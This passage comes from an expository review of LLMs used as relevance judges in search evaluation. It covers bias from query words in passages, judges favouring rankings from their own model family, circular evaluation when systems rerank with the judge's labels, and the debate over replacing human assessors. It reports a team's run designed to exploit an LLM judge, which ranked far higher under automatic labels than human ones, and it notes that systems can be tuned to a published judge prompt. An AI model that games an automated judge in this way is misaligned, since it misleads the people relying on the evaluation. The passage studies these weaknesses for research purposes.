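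In a follow-up, *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, Fernandes and Pereira (2026) repeated the good result on nDCG and MRR with the decision model Jev, whose labels gave τ values of 0.90 to 0.93 on NormasTCU and a second legal collection. They didn't rank the systems by precision or recall, so the earlier, weaker result on those metrics is still untested on other collections.

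Subtopic recall and the share of satisfied intents both add up yes/no labels and give no extra credit for a high rank within the cut-off. That makes them closer to precision and recall in the top ten than to nDCG, so the precision and recall results matter more for intents. This is an inference, because Fernandes and colleagues didn't test any intent-level scores, but a good τ on nDCG may not carry over to them.

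### Query words, paraphrases and length

An LLM can give a document a higher grade because the document contains the query's words, even if it doesn't answer the query. Alaofi and colleagues showed this with models from 2023 and 2024. Overall agreement with human labels can still look normal when this happens.

Newer models still overrate irrelevant passages that contain the query text, though to very different degrees. Yu and colleagues added the query to passages that both the assessors and the model had rejected. Google's Gemma-3-4B then gave most of those passages the top grade, while Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B were much more resistant. These are all small models, so the test can't show how far the strongest current models share the weakness.

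Yu and colleagues also added a sentence that answered the query without using the query's words. Most models then gave the passage a 1 or a 2 and rarely a 3, which the researchers describe as a failure to recognise the answer. That seems harsh, because 2 is the grade on this scale for an answer hidden among unrelated text. These passages fit that description fairly well, so only the 1s are clearly too low.

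All four models also lowered their grades when an LLM shortened passages while keeping their meaning. BloomIntent's judge reads only titles and previews, so it might underrate some good pages just because the text is short, though nobody has tested this on results pages.

*LLMs as Assessors* found little sign of the word effect in ordinary documents. Among highly ranked non-relevant articles, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of relevance had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with a keyword-matching score. But these articles all came from the top 100 of a merged ranking, so most probably matched the query well, and a correlation measured over a narrow range of matching scores tends to be weak.

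A team can use its own gold labels to check whether the judge rewards pages for repeating the intent. It would compare the share of the intent sentence's words found in pages the judge wrongly accepted with the share in pages it rightly rejected. A much higher share in the wrongly accepted pages would suggest that the judge rewards repetition. In Alaofi and colleagues' data, the passages that GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, and those it rightly rejected contained 69%.

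### When the judge and the ranker are both LLMs

Many search systems now use an LLM to reorder their results by estimating how relevant each document is to the query. An LLM judge does nearly the same job. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) tested whether this similarity makes the judge favour such systems.

The study took the top 100 keyword search results for each query in the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning collections and reordered them with thirteen set-ups. Seven used language models, and the other six, called oracles, used the NIST labels. One oracle put the results in perfect order, and the other five damaged that order by swapping good results with bad ones. The table shows nDCG over the top ten for some of the 2019 rankings.

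| Ranking | Scored with NIST labels | Scored by Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Reordered by FLAN-T5-XXL | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Reordered by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| NIST order with the two best and two worst results swapped | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Perfect NIST order | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The FLAN-T5 ranking and the damaged NIST order tied under the human labels, but Gemini 1.5 Pro scored the FLAN-T5 ranking far higher. In both years, it placed all seven LLM rankings above the perfect order. FLAN-T5 is an older model from a different family, so the preference is not limited to rankings from models in the judge's family.

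Part of this could be reasonable disagreement between labellers. The oracles follow the NIST labels exactly, so any second labeller, human or not, would probably score them lower. On yes/no labels for 2019, Gemini 1.5 Pro's κ with NIST was 0.46, near the top of the range that Parry and colleagues found between people on that collection. The experiment did not have a second group of people score the rankings, which would have shown how much of the reversal is peculiar to an LLM judge.

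Meng and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing judges with each other. They turned eight reranking models into judges and had each one score a keyword search and the same search reordered by each of the eight models. The judges rated their own model's ranking highest, then those of models from the same family, then the rest. A judge can favour itself in this way and still pass validation against human labels. These judges matched or beat UMBRELA's agreement with NIST in about 40% of cases and its ranking of systems in about half.

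In the extreme case, a system sorts its results by the judge's own grades, and the judge will score that order as nearly ideal, however wrong the grades are. Clarke and Dietz simulated this by reordering the results of every system in the 2024 RAG track with UMBRELA's labels and then scoring them with the same labels.

| Systems compared | τ between UMBRELA and human labels, original runs | After every system used UMBRELA to reorder |
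|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five reordered systems, τ was −0.40, so most pairs were in the wrong order, although five systems make only ten pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels and between 0.68 and 0.72 with human ones. Reordering did improve the results as judged by humans, so UMBRELA's labels were useful for building the systems, but they could no longer measure the quality of systems that used them.

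In practice, a search system and its LLM judge usually overlap only partly. A team at Waterloo submitted a 2024 run designed to exploit the evaluation, using GPT-4o with a prompt different from UMBRELA's. It placed fifth under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under human labels. Another of the team's runs had an LLM reorder the track's baseline. It rose from ninth to fourth under human labels and from seventh to third under UMBRELA's, so using an LLM to rank doesn't always produce a false gain.

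Cheaper LLM judges make it more likely that the same model will both rank search results and label them. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) considered the argument that a judge might be too expensive to use as a search system. That argument is now much weaker. Fernandes and Pereira used Jev to label documents and also to reorder 1,000 results per query. The reordering raised nDCG by 90% on a collection of web passages with LLM-made labels, and by 13% on NormasTCU, which has expert labels. Differences in document length and in how many results Jev reordered may explain the gap, but some of the 90% could come from agreement between the model that reordered the results and the model that labeled them.

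Text written by an LLM seems to be less of a problem. Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite 4,000 passages and asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to grade the originals and the rewrites. The rewrites got slightly more low grades and no more high ones. Replacing the originals with rewrites in the perfect ranking changed its score by less than 0.02 in either year. The test found no bias towards AI-written text, but it covered only short passages, with one rewriter and one judge from the same model family. It doesn't rule out bias on whole web pages written to attract searchers.

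### One model writing the intents, ranking and judging

In intent-level evaluation, one LLM, or several with similar training, may write the list of intents as well as reorder the results and judge them.

Suppose people who search "Hawaii honeymoon" have ten equally common needs. An LLM lists eight and misses two, perhaps wheelchair access and travelling with a child. Engine A uses the same LLM to expand queries, so it serves the eight listed needs but not the two missing ones. Engine B serves six of the listed needs and both missing ones.

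| | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|
| Needs served, out of all ten | 8 | 8 |
| Needs served, out of the eight listed | 8 | 6 |
| Score in the evaluation | 100% | 75% |

The engines are equally good, but A appears to lead by 25 points. The judge made no mistakes, so its κ against human experts on these intents would be 1. PPI wouldn't help either, because the team would draw its gold labels from the same list of eight.

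Balog, Meng and Clarke and their colleagues tested the overlap between ranker and judge but not lists of intents, so the rest of this argument is inference. The nearest evidence is in *The Coverage Illusion*, where an LLM search step helped much more on synthetic queries than on real ones, but that study didn't examine intents either.

A team could test this inference by counting how many real follow-up queries in its logs have no counterpart in the generated list. Choi and colleagues didn't do this. Interviews or a list written by people would cover some of the needs that follow-up queries leave out.

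### Can automatic labels replace assessors?

Both sides of this dispute agree on most of the numbers. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded from the 2024 RAG track that UMBRELA's labels "can replace fully manual judgments to accurately capture run-level effectiveness". Clarke and Dietz recomputed the ranking of runs and found nearly the same τ, but they reject that conclusion, as does Soboroff (2024) in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*.

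One disagreement is about how the labels will be used. Upadhyay and colleagues studied the ranking of a varied set of runs that teams submitted once. Clarke and Dietz consider a test collection that researchers reuse for years, where a new method counts as progress if it narrowly beats the best existing one. The top of the ranking then matters most, and automatic and human labels differed most there in 2024. However, Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the differences may be noise, since the human ranking rests on 27 queries. Each query also had only one assessor, which further weakens the evidence.

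Clarke and Dietz predict that agreement between automatic and human labels will fall as developers build LLM judges into their systems. Agreement on the full ranking of runs was still high in the 2025 track, but the strongest runs' human scores were too close together to show whether agreement had fallen among them.

The most basic disagreement is over what makes a label count as evidence. Clarke and Dietz argue that a gold standard has to come from people because search systems exist to serve people. Faggioli and colleagues likewise write that "LLMs are not people." Better agreement can't answer this objection, because the objection isn't about accuracy. Mansour and colleagues' models may have labelled 22 podcast segments better than the assessor, but they aren't the users a search system serves.

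The objection also counts against many human labels, because a crowd worker who judges a stranger's query has to guess what that person wanted. Thomas and colleagues replaced this kind of labeller at Bing and used the searchers' own judgments as gold labels. On this point, their practice is closer to Clarke and Dietz's principle than the papers' titles suggest.

Soboroff also argues that an automatic evaluation can be a useful measurement when the judge has more information than the systems it measures, such as relevance judgments for the test topics. Otherwise, it only compares them with another system. The ExecJudges programs written with 16 human labels per topic meet the condition for a useful measurement. Bing's judge partly meets it, because gold labels shaped its prompt but don't cover every query it labels. BloomIntent's judge has only the intent, the results page and GPT-4o's existing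 knowledge, so it doesn't meet the condition unless a team adds human labels for its own queries.

The evidence favours Upadhyay and colleagues when the goal is to rank a varied set of systems that weren't built with the judge. Clarke and Dietz have the better case when the goal is a lasting benchmark, or a comparison between a system that uses an LLM ranker and one that doesn't. A team at a search company often needs that comparison to evaluate adding an LLM ranker.

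### Published guidelines

Balog and colleagues argue that LLM judges should help people use their limited time better, not replace them. They give four guidelines for using such judges, and each has limits.

**Using the same judge for every system** prevents one system from getting a more generous grader than another. They also advise against using an LLM only to fill gaps in human labels, since a system with many unjudged results would then get more of the LLM's generous grades. The ExecJudges tests suggest that this risk can be small when the judge has learned from the topic's human labels. However, using one judge throughout doesn't remove its preference for LLM rankers. The same judge scored every system in Balog and colleagues' own experiment.

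Teams should report the judge's model version, prompt and settings so that others can repeat the evaluation. Publishing the prompt also lets developers tune a system to the judge, so the team needs some human labels that nobody can tune to.

Using several LLMs as judges can offset a model's preference for its own family, but only if the models make different mistakes. On NormasTCU, weighted κ was 0.63 to 0.91 between sets of LLM labels, but only 0.32 to 0.53 between LLMs and experts. The models shared many of their disagreements with the experts, and a majority vote would preserve them.

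**Checking the results against human judgments on a representative sample** is the only one of the four that can reveal an error all the models share. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns of a group of mistakes in such checks, which it calls "Meta-Eval", that make an evaluation look more reliable than it is. For example, a sample drawn only from the old search system can't show how the judge treats the new one.

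The sample therefore needs enough results from both systems. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 25% of the old system's failures and 35% of the new system's, because the new one uses an LLM to rank. With 100 human-checked failures from each system, the standard error of the difference would be about six points, too large to establish a ten-point gap. With 300 from each, it would be under four points, usually small enough to detect the gap.
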